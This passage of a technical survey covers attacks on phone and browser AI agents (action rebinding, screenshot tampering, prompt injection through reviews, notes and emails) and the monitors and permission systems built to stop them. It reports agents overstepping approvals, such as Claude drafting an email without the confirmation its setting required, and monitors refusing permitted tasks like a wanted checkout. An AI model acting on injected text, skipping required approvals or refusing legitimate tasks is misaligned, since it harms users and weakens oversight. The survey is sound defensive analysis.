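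The gap is difficult to hit. Suppose that planning takes between a and b seconds, with every duration equally likely, and that the gap lasts w seconds. An attacker who changes the page at one chosen moment then succeeds with a probability of at most

w / (b − a).

For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds and a gap of 0.13 seconds, this is 2.6%. In practice, Jiang and colleagues succeeded in 2 of 1,000 attempts with a fixed delay and 3 of 1,000 with a random one. At 0.3% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, although many of the failures would trigger alerts.

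These odds also depend on the attacker not knowing when the check happens. Zhang and colleagues' test app watched a shared folder for new screenshots to alter. If a phone agent saved its second screenshot to the same folder, a malicious app could tell from the new file that the check had just begun and time its switch accordingly.

### Naming the element instead of the position

An agent can also specify a particular element, so that its action still reaches that element when the layout changes. If the element has disappeared, the action will typically fail instead of landing on something else. Of the ten browser agents that Jiang and colleagues tested, three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) resisted all five cases involving a changed layout, and the other seven failed all five.

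This protection works only if the reference to the element lasts until the system delivers the action. Midscene, one of the seven, reads the page's structure but clicks by position. The Android agents Droidrun and AppAgent choose a component from the interface description, then tap the coordinates of its centre. Qian and colleagues showed that this left both Android agents open to action rebinding.

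*Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the live interface element immediately before a desktop agent uses it. If the element is missing, ambiguous or replaced, the software rejects the action rather than substituting an element with a similar name. When the agent clicks by position, the software compares the visible windows, their stacking order and the active window with the layout at the last screenshot. If these differ, it blocks the click and returns a new screenshot. This comparison does not cover the contents of each window, so it could miss a change to a web page. The system's benchmarks measure task performance and do not test resistance to attack.

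The comparison has to use the live screen. *Nexus* (2026) tests a browser system that numbers its snapshots and rejects actions based on an old one. The system rejected both outdated actions when a newer snapshot existed, but it allowed both outdated actions when the page had changed and no newer snapshot existed.

*RunAgent SuperBrowser* (2026) uses a browser function that lists the elements at the click point, and checks that the intended one is on top before clicking. This should reveal a transparent layer like Xu's, since the layer has to be on top to receive the click. However, the check and the click are separate steps.

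Software should separately confirm which field has focus before it sends any text. *WebFovea* (2026) explains that keystrokes go to whichever element has focus, so a slightly misplaced click can send text to the wrong field. The grocery assistant, for example, might type a door code into a public review box instead of the delivery notes.

On phones, the nearest equivalents are designed to prevent ordinary mistakes. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an Android agent of the same name, whose fast mode selects from a list of elements instead of generating coordinates. Before the agent presses a button such as "Submit" or "Pay", a model checks that the screenshot shows every value the task requires. This could catch an order for two copies when the user asked for three.

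*UIAnchor* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that checks each target before acting and the result afterwards. The agent takes about two seconds per step, faster than any that Qian and colleagues timed. But the check before the action mainly establishes whether the agent has identified its target with enough confidence. The agent can reuse a stored description when the screen seems stable, so it might miss a last-moment switch.

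Identifying the right element does not help if its effect changes before the agent acts. In one of Jiang and colleagues' cases, the user wanted a ticket for no more than $600, but the price rose from $500 to $700 while the agent was planning. All ten agents failed, including the three that named the right button.

### Combining the check with delivery

The strongest option is for the system that delivers the input to make the final comparison itself. The agent would submit its action along with the conditions under which it still makes sense:

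deliver a only if app = A, element = e and values = v at time T_a.

For the grocery order, the conditions might be that the genuine grocery app is in front, the button is the same "Pay" button the assistant saw, and the total has not changed. If any condition fails, the system would return an error and the assistant would look again.

An ordinary program can't provide this guarantee because, after it checks which app is in front, it can't stop another app from taking that place before its next command. The operating system controls the order of windows and the delivery of input, so it could hold back a window change while it checks the target and delivers the input. On a web page, the browser would have to do this, since the operating system can identify the browser window but not the page's buttons and prices. A phone app that draws its own interface would similarly need to supply the values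 to compare.

Android does not confirm the target of an ordinary tap. Qian and colleagues explain that it sends the tap to whatever component is at the given coordinates, and that agents cannot tie the tap to a particular app or component. An accessibility service can act on a chosen node instead, but this does not make the action conditional on the price. Android Computer Control's strict policy limits in advance which apps a tap can reach by keeping unlisted apps off the assistant's display, but it does not check the button or the total.

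Jiang and colleagues propose two browser features. One would accept an action with a precondition, such as the target's identity and position, and carry out the action only if the precondition still held. The other would briefly freeze part of the page while the agent acted. Browsers offer neither as a general feature.

Xu argues that making observation and action a single step would require freezing the whole operating system, which would disrupt other programs. That is a good objection to holding the screen still for several seconds while the model reasons. A conditional action avoids the problem because the screen has to stay still only for the final comparison and delivery.

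### Liu and colleagues' two-channel classifier

All these comparisons assume that the agent chose the right target. If it misread an accurate screenshot, the target may be wrong even though it hasn't changed. Liu and colleagues, who defined the visual confused deputy, address this with a classifier that runs outside the agent and examines each click in two ways.

The image check crops the area around the click point and compares it with stored pictures of permitted and restricted buttons. The text check compares the agent's stated reason for the click with stored descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable intentions. Each check uses the closest match, and the classifier blocks the click if either check fails. Other monitors make a broader check of whether an action fits the user's task.

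The two checks catch different problems. In 20 scenarios with identical grey buttons such as "Send", the image check caught none of the dangerous clicks and the text check caught all of them. However, the stated reasons clearly distinguished dangerous clicks from safe ones, such as "sending stolen API keys" versus sending a weekly status report. A deceived agent may give an innocent reason for a dangerous click.

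The team ran a broader test on 260 screenshots of professional software, simulating one correct click and three wrong clicks on each, for 1,040 cases in total. The best version of the classifier blocked 87.4% of the wrong clicks (its recall) and allowed 88.8% of the correct ones (its specificity). It therefore missed about 98 of the 780 wrong clicks and blocked about 29 of the 260 correct ones. Each decision took about 14 milliseconds on an AMD MI300X, a data-centre processor, so the delay on a phone could be much longer.

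False blocks add up over a task. If errors are independent, the chance that 20 correct clicks all pass is

0.888²⁰ ≈ 0.093.

Only about 9% of 20-click tasks would finish without a false block. On average, the classifier would wrongly stop a little over two clicks per task. Asking the user to confirm each blocked click would let the task continue, but the questions would soon become tiresome. Real errors may cluster on particular icons or apps, which would leave more tasks free of interruptions but interrupt others much more often.

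The test also contained far more wrong clicks than a capable agent would make. If 5% of an agent's clicks were wrong, only about 29% of the clicks the classifier blocked would be wrong.

Another experiment suggests that some successful blocks have little to do with the agent's mistake. In 13 scenarios, the classifier blocked all seven harmful actions, but also two of the six safe ones. Liu and colleagues judged that only one of the seven involved a real mismatch between intention and target, in which the agent meant to press "Cancel" but hit "Install Now". In the other six, the classifier blocked the click because the button itself looked dangerous.

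Someone also has to choose and maintain the stored examples. With one comparison method, doubling the number of text examples reduced the share of safe actions allowed from 50% to 17%, because some of the new descriptions of dangerous actions resembled descriptions of ordinary actions.

Better examples would not remove some of the classifier's limits. It does not examine typed text, so it could allow a click on "Send" even if the message contains the door code. It evaluates each click separately, so it can miss harm caused by a series of individually harmless clicks. If it receives the same altered screenshot as the agent, its image check will approve the same false button. If the screenshot is genuine but several seconds old, the check will miss a button that has since changed. The classifier therefore needs its own fresh screenshot, taken by software that the agent does not control.

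### Protecting the screenshot and the input

A check made at the right moment still fails if it relies on a false view of the screen. Zhang and colleagues propose several protections, some closer to practical use than others.

| Protection | What it would stop | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Send screenshots directly, without a shared file | Another app altering the image in storage | In use in MobA and Android Computer Control |
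| Restrict who can receive text sent to the keyboard | Another app intercepting the text | Android supports it, but three of the five agents tested left the channel open |
| Sign interface elements, or show sensitive dialogs in a protected environment | A convincing imitation of a login screen or system dialog | Proposal |

An agent that has to use files could take several screenshots in quick succession and compare them, but an attacker who altered all of them in the same way would pass this test.

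The weakness in text input came from the agents sending text to a special keyboard app as a broadcast, a message that other apps can receive. Open-AutoGLM sent all its text this way, while MobA and Mobile-Agent-v3 did so only for characters that the ordinary input command could not handle. Developers can fix this by addressing the broadcast to one specific component, or by requiring a permission available only to apps signed with the same developer key. Neither fix stops a malicious accessibility service from reading the text once it appears in a field.

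AppAgent and AppAgentX avoided the broadcast by sending text through a command on the connected PC, but they built that command in a way that let an attacker who could influence the text add a second command for the PC to run. Passing the text as a separate argument prevents this, because the PC then treats every character as text.

Proving that a screen is genuine is harder, because Android still lacks a trusted indicator for third-party agents. Signed elements would let the operating system prove which app drew a login box, and an agent could refuse to enter a password without that proof. The proof would have to reach the agent through a channel that other apps cannot write to, because a malicious app could easily draw an official-looking badge.

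## Monitoring the agent's actions while it runs

A runtime monitor is a component outside the agent that examines each proposed action for problems that a check on the target would miss, and can block the action before the system carries it out. For example, a target check can confirm that a tap will reach the "Pay" button in the genuine grocery app, but it doesn't establish whether the assistant should pay for a basket that now contains a gift pack nobody asked for.

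The monitor receives the proposed action and usually the user's request. It may also receive the agent's earlier actions, or some of what the agent has seen. It can allow the action, block it, ask the user, or tell the agent to replan. Replanning avoids interrupting the user, but it gives a misled agent another chance to find a route the monitor will accept. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, therefore asks the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session.

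### How much the monitor should see

The central design choice is how much of the agent's view to share with the monitor. If the monitor reads the coffee page, the hostile review can mislead it along with the assistant, but without the page it may lack the information to judge whether the gift pack is a sensible substitute.

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the first problem. A phone agent opened a note app containing a planted instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. A general-purpose vision model, used as the monitor, saw the same screen and labelled the agent's next step, opening a share-trading app, as safe.

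Chrome's User Alignment Critic avoids this because, according to Parker, it receives only metadata about the agent's chosen action and no unfiltered web content. The Critic is a separate model, built with Gemini, that runs after the planning model has chosen an action. If the action doesn't serve the user's goal, the Critic vetoes it and gives the planning model feedback so it can make a new plan. After repeated failures, the planning model can hand control back to the user. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome's AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) reported that Google launched Chrome's agent, auto browse, in January 2026. In August, Berschadski described the Critic as part of auto browse.

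Text on a page cannot reach the Critic directly, but it can still influence the planning model that proposes the action. Parker does not list the fields in the metadata. If they include text that the agent is about to type, an attacker's words could reach the Critic. The Critic should easily reject a visit to the bank's site during a grocery order. The gift pack is harder to judge, because buying coffee fits the request and the reason for choosing this product is on a page the Critic never sees.

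Chrome also has a prompt-injection classifier, which, by contrast, reads every page the agent sees, looks for content that deliberately targets the model, and prevents actions based on that content. It runs while the planning model is working, which should limit the extra delay. Because the classifier reads hostile text, an attacker can adjust the wording until the classifier misses it, and Parker accepts that the classifier cannot flag everything.

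An attack on Chrome has to get past both checks, so each can stop some attacks that the other misses. A review that calmly recommends the gift pack might still pass both, since it reads like an ordinary opinion and leads to an ordinary purchase. Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated hostile sites and measures how often they succeed, but neither Parker nor Berschadski reports the success rates or the number of false alarms.

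### Testing a monitor with a restricted view

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, and gives figures for, a classifier built on a similar principle that replaces the user's approval of each command. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the results of those calls because they can contain hostile text, and removes the agent's own explanations so that they cannot sway the classifier toward approval. A separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning for the agent if it finds any.

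Anthropic tested two alternatives to this design. When the classifier could also see the agent's explanations and the tool results, it caught fewer real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Hiding the user's messages along with the explanations and tool results made it miss fewer dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

If the agent cancels a computing job by its number, the classifier cannot determine from its restricted view whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up. The same problem applies to a grocery order number.

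On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but interpreted the user's words too broadly, for example by treating a general request to tidy up as consent to an irreversible change. Giving the classifier more of the agent's inputs might not have prevented these errors.

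A monitor can also get context from sources an attacker does not control. After the safety firm Apollo Research attacked the classifier, Anthropic gave the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. A grocery monitor could look up last week's order for itself and find that it contained no gift pack, without reading any reviews.

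### Fixed rules on a local computer

Some monitors don't use a model. *AgentWall* (Aravind, 2026) describes one for agents that run on a developer's own machine. The monitor sits between the agent and its tools and compares each call with a list of written rules. A rule can refer to the type of action, the file path, the command or the network address, and it either allows the call, denies it or asks for approval. The default rules allow the agent to read project files, deny it access to private keys, and require approval before it installs software with administrator rights. AgentWall also keeps its own log of every decision.

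Aravind tested AgentWall with a script that sent 14 tool calls through the monitor. It made the expected decision on 13, in an average of 0.2 milliseconds. The other call was a command to delete a temporary folder. AgentWall should have asked before allowing it, but blocked it because a rule against deleting the whole disk matched the first few characters of the command.

No agent took part in these tests, and no attacker tried to reword a forbidden command. The tests therefore show that the rules work as written on a few typical calls, but they don't measure how many harmful actions the rules would miss. IBM's penetration testers got past a list of approved commands because some of those commands could start other programs, and a list like AgentWall's could have similar gaps. Fixed rules also need something to match, such as the path or program name in a shell command, and a tap at (450,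 320) contains neither.

### Rules that depend on the task

A fixed rule cannot capture that sending an email is fine in one task and suspicious in another. Cai, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, propose AgentSentry, which gives an agent permissions for one task and revokes them when the task ends. It turns the user's request into a short list of rules based on prepared templates. Each rule has the form

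(agent, resource, operation, context) → allow or deny,

where the context ties the rule to a particular task and its lifetime. AgentSentry denies any action that no rule allows.

In the team's demonstration of AgentSentry, a user asked the agent to register for an app, which required a verification code sent by email. The policy for this task let the agent read emails from the expected sender but not send any. The verification email also contained an instruction to forward the user's private emails to an attacker. AgentSentry blocked the forwarding because the agent had no permission to send emails, and the agent finished the registration. Limiting which senders' emails the agent could read did not help, because the hostile instruction was in the email it needed.

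The paper tests only that attack and gives no figures for false alarms or delay. For the grocery order, this kind of policy would keep the assistant out of the messaging and bank apps. It would probably still allow changes to the basket and the delivery notes, since a normal order can need both.

CSAgent, which Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, designed, adds conditions to each permission. Developers prepare its policies in advance, with help from a language model that predicts why users might want each function. If P_f(i) is the set of rules for function f under intent i, CSAgent allows the function only when

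every rule in P_f(i) is true in the current context.

For example, an agent clearing out temporary files may delete a file only if it is old and in a temporary folder. If the user asked to remove a specific file, the agent may delete only the file named in the request, and only if it is not critical to the system. A grocery app's policy for repeating an order could require every item to match the earlier order, which would block the gift pack.

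CSAgent uses a model once per request, to identify the user's intent while the agent starts planning. Ordinary software then checks each action against the rules before the agent takes it. To interpret a tap at (450, 320), for example, CSAgent finds the element at those coordinates in the structured description of the screen and maps it to a function in the app's code. This works only in apps whose source code the developers have analysed.

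The team tested CSAgent on three benchmarks. On AgentDojo, it cut the success rate of attacks from 47.2% to 2.0%. The other two, AgentBench for command-line agents and AndroidWorld for phone agents, had no suitable attacks, so the team paired user requests with actions that did not match them. CSAgent let through 0.1% of these actions on AgentBench and 1.2% on AndroidWorld. The overall figure of 99.36% of attacks blocked comes from the geometric mean of the three rates, whereas an ordinary average would give 98.9%.

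CSAgent's delay averaged 6.83%, but it ranged from under 5% on AgentBench and AndroidWorld to 48% on AgentDojo. CSAgent also reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks that agents completed under attack, from 53.8% to 35.5% overall and from 64.8% to 18.1% on the Slack messaging tasks. It treated online content as untrusted, so it blocked many actions that depended on that content, much as the labels in FIDES did. The tests ended a task at the first failed check. In normal use, CSAgent would ask the user or send the agent back to replan, which should allow agents to complete some of these tasks but with more interruptions.

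Gong and colleagues assume that the operating system and the apps are not malicious, so their results do not cover the unfamiliar notes app, which might draw a false window or switch apps just before a tap.

### Predicting the result of an action

SeerGuard, the system that Yu and colleagues built, tries to judge an action by what it will lead to. It first screens the user's request and refuses openly harmful ones. Then, before each action a_t, it takes the current screen o_t and produces

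(ŝ_{t+1}, l, r) = G(o_t, a_t),

where ŝ_{t+1} is a description in words of the next screen, l is a label of safe or unsafe, and r is a short reason. Predicting words takes much less computing than drawing the future screen, and is usually enough to judge safety. If the label is unsafe, SeerGuard ends the task.

The test used MobileSafetyBench, with 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. Yu and colleagues combine the two kinds of error into one score,

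α × (share of high-risk tasks completed) + (1 − α) × (share of low-risk tasks refused),

and publish it for several values of α, the weight given to harm. Two of those values are enough to solve for the underlying rates. A second score, which rewards correct behaviour, yields the share of low-risk tasks completed in the same way. The table shows these rates, without SeerGuard and then with it.

| Agent's model | High-risk tasks completed | Low-risk tasks refused | Low-risk tasks completed |
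|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 1% → 22% | 92% → 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 0% → 26% | 93% → 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 0% → 17% | 42% → 34% |

SeerGuard prevented about two thirds of the harmful outcomes. The two stronger agents completed roughly a quarter fewer of the harmless tasks, a loss of usability that the paper describes as minimal. In a separate test on 204 recorded phone sessions, half of them unsafe, SeerGuard's model flagged 79% of the unsafe sessions and about 40% of the safe ones. The second figure is calculated from the model's published precision.

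The training data may explain part of this. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt, and pressing the checkout button is labelled "unsafe" on the grounds that the payment is unauthorised. A model trained on such examples could refuse to complete a grocery order the user wanted. Prediction errors probably contribute too, since the model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people.

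On six sample tasks, SeerGuard took about half a second to screen the request and about 1.7 seconds to check each action. Average task time on the full benchmark still fell from 3.49 to 3.35 minutes because SeerGuard ended risky tasks early. However, each action check lengthens the time between the agent's observation and its action.

### Comparing the results

| Monitor | Test | Harm that got through | False alarms | Added delay |
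|---|---|---|---|---|
| User Alignment Critic | No published results | – | – | – |
| Claude Code's classifier | Real and synthetic tool calls | 17% of 52 real cases, 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic leaks | 0.4% of harmless calls | Not given |
| AgentWall | 14 scripted calls | None | One refusal that should have been a question | 0.2 milliseconds per call |
| AgentSentry | One demonstration | None | Not measured | Not measured |
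| CSAgent | Three benchmarks | 0.1% to 2.0% of attacks | Not reported separately | Under 5% on two benchmarks, 48% on the third |
| SeerGuard | 250 phone tasks, three agents | 13% to 16% of high-risk tasks | 17% to 26% of low-risk tasks refused | About 1.7 seconds per action |

These figures do not support a ranking. Claude Code's false-alarm rate is per call, while SeerGuard's is per task. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one false alarm in about 18% of tasks with 50 calls, close to SeerGuard's lowest rate. The consequences also differ, since a false alarm usually causes one retry in Claude Code but ends the task in SeerGuard.

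The tests also cover different kinds of harm. Some of SeerGuard's high-risk tasks are harmful requests from the user, such as sending a threat. Most of CSAgent's test cases are mismatches that the researchers wrote, and Claude Code's 52 real cases come from an agent trying too hard to help. None of these tests had an attacker who studied the monitor and adjusted the attack until it worked. Apollo came closest, with attacks built to find where Claude Code's classifier fails.

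### Approval fatigue

When a monitor cannot determine whether to allow an action, it usually prompts the user to decide. This works only if the user reads the prompt and can judge the right answer. People who face many such prompts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 users of AI agents. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

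Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This could mean that most commands are harmless, so the company ran an experiment. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's classifier blocked 89% of them. Testers rejected about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

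Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own at risk and might have been more careful if they had. But this is a weaker explanation for why they became less careful as the session went on. Fatigue cannot fully explain their mistakes either, because they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

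Approval prompts often leave out what a person needs to know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the raw command on a single line and keep more informative displays for rarer requests. A user who approves a command to run a setup script is approving whatever the script contains. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people do object when they can see what the agent intends.

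*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The prompt "Add this phone number to the delivery notes?" sounds harmless unless it also mentions that the instruction came from a stranger's review. A provenance label could supply that fact.

Some systems learn from past approvals when to stop asking the user for permission. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, in which case the system would learn to copy the user's inattention. Other products have a second model judge requests instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a model that judges requests by the coding agent Codex to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI found that it approved 99.1% of these requests in a sample of internal use, which shows how rarely it interrupts the work but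 not whether it stops the right actions.

### How commercial agents ask for permission

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, classified 21 proposed permission systems by how users state their wishes, how the system turns those wishes into rules, and how it enforces them. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, a formal basis for the rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None fully combined all three, though AC4A and PRUDENTIA came closest. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

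In May and June 2026, they also tried five commercial agents and found that these tended either to ask the user constantly or to rely on automatic review that the user could barely see or control.

| Agent | What Michael and Roesner found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Required approval for every action that had a permission setting, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Had no permission settings for its remote browser, and freely used services such as Gmail there |
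| Claude | Sometimes skipped the question even when the setting was "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork | Gave no way to revoke access to a folder within an existing session |
| Codex | Had optional automatic review, which covered either every tool in a session or none |

In the Claude case, the agent created an email draft without asking, and the browser's record of the call listed it as needing no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but the user had chosen a setting that appeared to guarantee that the agent would ask first.

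The products are closed, so Michael and Roesner could observe only their behaviour, which has since changed. In August, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. Users will see fewer questions, so it matters more that they can find out what the reviewer allowed.

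### When the agent answers the question

Operating systems also ask users for permission, and a phone agent may answer these dialogs itself. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested how well agents do this when nobody is attacking them. Four models carried out 67 ordinary tasks in five Android apps, with a permission dialog appearing at the third step. Each model did every task four times, with a different dialog each time, for 1,072 trials in total. One dialog requested something the task needed, such as notifications for an alarm clock. The others requested something merely convenient, irrelevant or highly sensitive, such as the microphone for the same clock.

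| Model | Granted needed permissions | Granted unnecessary permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 69.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.5% | 56.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74.2% | 26.8% |
| GPT-5 | 67.6% | 25.6% |

The agents' answers depended heavily on which app appeared to be asking. During a calendar task, they granted a request from the calendar app in 26 of 32 trials. When the researchers changed only the name of the requesting app to PiMusic, a music player, the agents never granted it. The task also mattered. In one dialog, the calendar app asked for the user's contacts to share playlists, which makes little sense for a calendar app. The agents granted this request in 6 of 41 trials during a music task but 43 of 56 during a calendar task. A malicious app could exploit this by requesting access while the agent is using it for something related.

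Better instructions helped unevenly. Telling the models to work through whether the task strictly needed each permission cut unnecessary grants to 1.5% or less, but the models then granted only 16% to 53% of needed permissions. A shorter reminder worked well for Gemini, which cut unnecessary grants to 22.7% and still granted 94% of needed permissions, but GPT-5 began refusing most of the permissions it needed.

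The study used artificial dialogs, and it counts granting convenient but unnecessary permissions as an error, though some users would grant them. But a system can avoid relying on the agent's judgement about permissions. Android Computer Control, for example, keeps permission prompts off the assistant's display.

### Confirmations that never appear

Even an attentive user can reject an action only when asked about it. Parker describes three situations in which Chrome's agent stops for confirmation. Before the agent opens a banking or medical site, which Chrome identifies by checking the address against a fixed list, it asks the user to confirm. Before the agent signs in with a saved password, Chrome asks the user, and the model never has direct access to the password. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, the agent "will try to pause".

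The first two depend on events the browser can observe itself. The third requires something to recognise that a step is consequential. Parker compares this to Chrome's other safety classifiers, whose accuracy Google is still improving. Berschadski writes more firmly that Chrome requires explicit approval before any high-stakes action, but does not explain how Chrome identifies a high-stakes action that looks routine.

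The agents that Yu and colleagues tested can choose to ask the user, just as they can choose to tap or swipe. An agent that misunderstands the screen has no reason to ask. In the action-rebinding attack, the agent taps what it has identified as a button for creating a note, but the tap lands on "Purchase". A monitor that receives only the agent's description of the tap would have no reason to ask the user either.

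A confirmation question can also describe the wrong action. If the agent writes the summary shown to the user, the summary repeats the agent's mistake, and the user may approve "Add coffee to basket" when the button adds a gift pack. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system executes.

A confirmation would be more reliable if it were triggered by the event itself and took its details from that event. If the grocery app offered a payment function, the phone could stop the call and show the user the shop and the amount, whatever the agent believed it was doing. When the app draws its own "Pay" button, the phone receives only a tap, so the grocery app or the payment provider has to ask the user to confirm.

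## Who can enforce these controls on a shared platform

When the grocery assistant opens the coffee page, several parties each hold some of the facts needed to protect the user. The shop has a record that a customer wrote the hostile review. Android can identify the grocery app that drew the page, but not who wrote each sentence on it. The assistant's developer knows how its model tends to react to such text, and only the user knows whether they want a gift pack.

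The power to act on those facts is divided too, often along different lines.

| Control | Who has the necessary information | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting apps and add-ons | The app's developer knows the code, and the agent's developer knows how the agent reacts | The store, for the software it distributes |
| Separate workspace | The user and the agent know which apps the task needs | The operating system |
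| Filtering what the agent sees | The agent's software has the task, and the app knows what each part of its screen contains | The operating system, the browser or the agent's own software |
| Provenance labels | The app or website that stores the text | The agent's developer |
| Check at the moment of action | The agent has the intended target, and the app has the current button and price | The operating system or browser that delivers the input |
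| Runtime monitor | The user knows the goal, and the app's developer knows what each action does | Whoever runs the agent's software |
| Payment confirmation | The shop or payment provider | The shop or payment provider |

A party that can enforce a control therefore often needs information from another company. For example, Android could check the price before delivering a tap on "Pay" only if the grocery app supplied that price. The user has the final say in principle, but mostly exercises it by answering prompts that one of the companies wrote.

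On a Pixel phone, Google can combine more of these controls than anyone else because it supplies the operating system, the app store and Gemini. It can verify the grocery app's certificate, open the app on a separate display and have Gemini stop before checkout. An independent developer would need Google's help to do any of this.

### Interfaces that agents lack

An independent agent can't verify which app drew which part of the screen, because Android combines the apps' windows into one image before the screenshot is taken. Only the system maker could reliably supply the signed interface elements that would restore this information. The shop would still have to add its own label to customers' text.

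Overlays and shared storage cause problems for agents because they cross the boundaries between apps. Android allows both because ordinary apps use them, and removing them would break those apps. An agent's developer can avoid shared storage but can't stop another app from drawing on the user's display. Only the operating system can keep other apps' windows out of the agent's view.

Zhang and colleagues attribute several of the weaknesses they exploited to the lack of a dedicated way for Android apps to receive commands from agents. Without one, developers use channels meant for debugging, accessibility or messages between apps.

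The agent's developer can fix careless handling of files and commands, but only Google can add a proper interface to Android. Zhang and colleagues tried to report these weaknesses to the affected projects before publishing, but found that this was not always straightforward because several were open-source research projects.

Information also gets lost when agents from different companies work together. Suppose the grocery assistant asks the shop's agent to repeat an order, and the shop's agent asks a courier's agent for a delivery slot. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock warns that the agents can lose, along the way, the record of whom the request is for and what that person allowed.

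An existing extension of OAuth, a common system for granting access to online accounts, can produce a token that names the current agent and the earlier ones in the chain. Another standard, DPoP, ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. But DPoP's proof covers only the type of request and the address it goes to, not the request's contents, such as delivery notes.

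These standards record who is acting, but not who wrote the text that prompted the action. The assistant's software may label the coffee review as untrusted, but that label protects the next company's agent only if it is passed along with the text and both companies give it the same meaning. Silverlock calls for a shared vocabulary for operations, resources and task state, and points out that a remote tool server has its own connections and must enforce its own limits. The assistant's developer can choose whether to call the courier's server but can't control what that server does with the address.

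Silverlock's design carries restrictions from one task to the next, but only works if all the relevant traffic passes through its control points. That is realistic inside one company but much less realistic for a phone assistant that deals with unrelated shops. Even with a common label format, the receiving company would have to decide whether to believe the label. A shop could label its own advertisement as trusted, and a signature would prove only that the label came from the shop.

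### Google's rules and Google's assistant

Google's Play store bars general-purpose agents from acting autonomously through the Accessibility API. Google also keeps independent agents from using Computer Control, a better route that gives an agent a separate display. According to Android Developers, it is only for preinstalled assistants with a privileged permission.

Security is a good reason for the first restriction, since each additional agent with accessibility access gives attackers another powerful program to deceive. It is also a reason to limit Computer Control. If any app could request it, the unfamiliar notes app could ask to operate the bank app, and some users would agree.

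The competition concern is that Google both writes these rules and supplies an assistant that benefits from them. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* states that Android reserves many important features almost exclusively for Gemini, including the ability to act in other apps. About 60% of European mobile users have Google Android devices. Even with an excellent model, a rival assistant would struggle to compete if it could not see the screen or place an order.

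The security argument is weaker for Computer Control than for the Accessibility API, because Computer Control is the safer interface. People who want an independent agent today may have to leave debugging on and let the agent share a screen with every other app. Moving the agent to a separate display could make these users safer, but it would also increase the number of companies whose agents can operate other apps.

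Prompt injection can work against preinstalled assistants as well as outside agents. *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security firm SafeBreach hijacked Gemini's agent for Android functions through the text of notifications, without a malicious app on the phone. Google fixed the problem on its servers in November 2025, before SafeBreach published it, which is evidence that Google can repair its assistant quickly.

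### What the European Commission ordered

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that places obligations on very large platform companies, called gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the Android features its own services use. The Commission opened proceedings in January 2026 to specify what this means for AI assistants, and adopted its decision on 16 July.

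The decision covers 11 features. For five of them, Google may require an assistant to pass certification first. The table shows the features that most affect what an assistant can see and do.

| Feature | What it gives an assistant | May Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient data | Continuous access to the screen, microphone, camera and other sensors | No |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use of the user's context to make suggestions without a request | Yes |
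| Centralised app data | Data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Yes |
| Structured integration | Functions that apps offer, through AppFunctions | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operation of other apps, through Computer Control | Yes |
| System integration | Control of settings, media and other system functions | Yes |

Users still have to consent to each kind of access. Google must provide most of the features in Android 18, no later than 1 August 2027.

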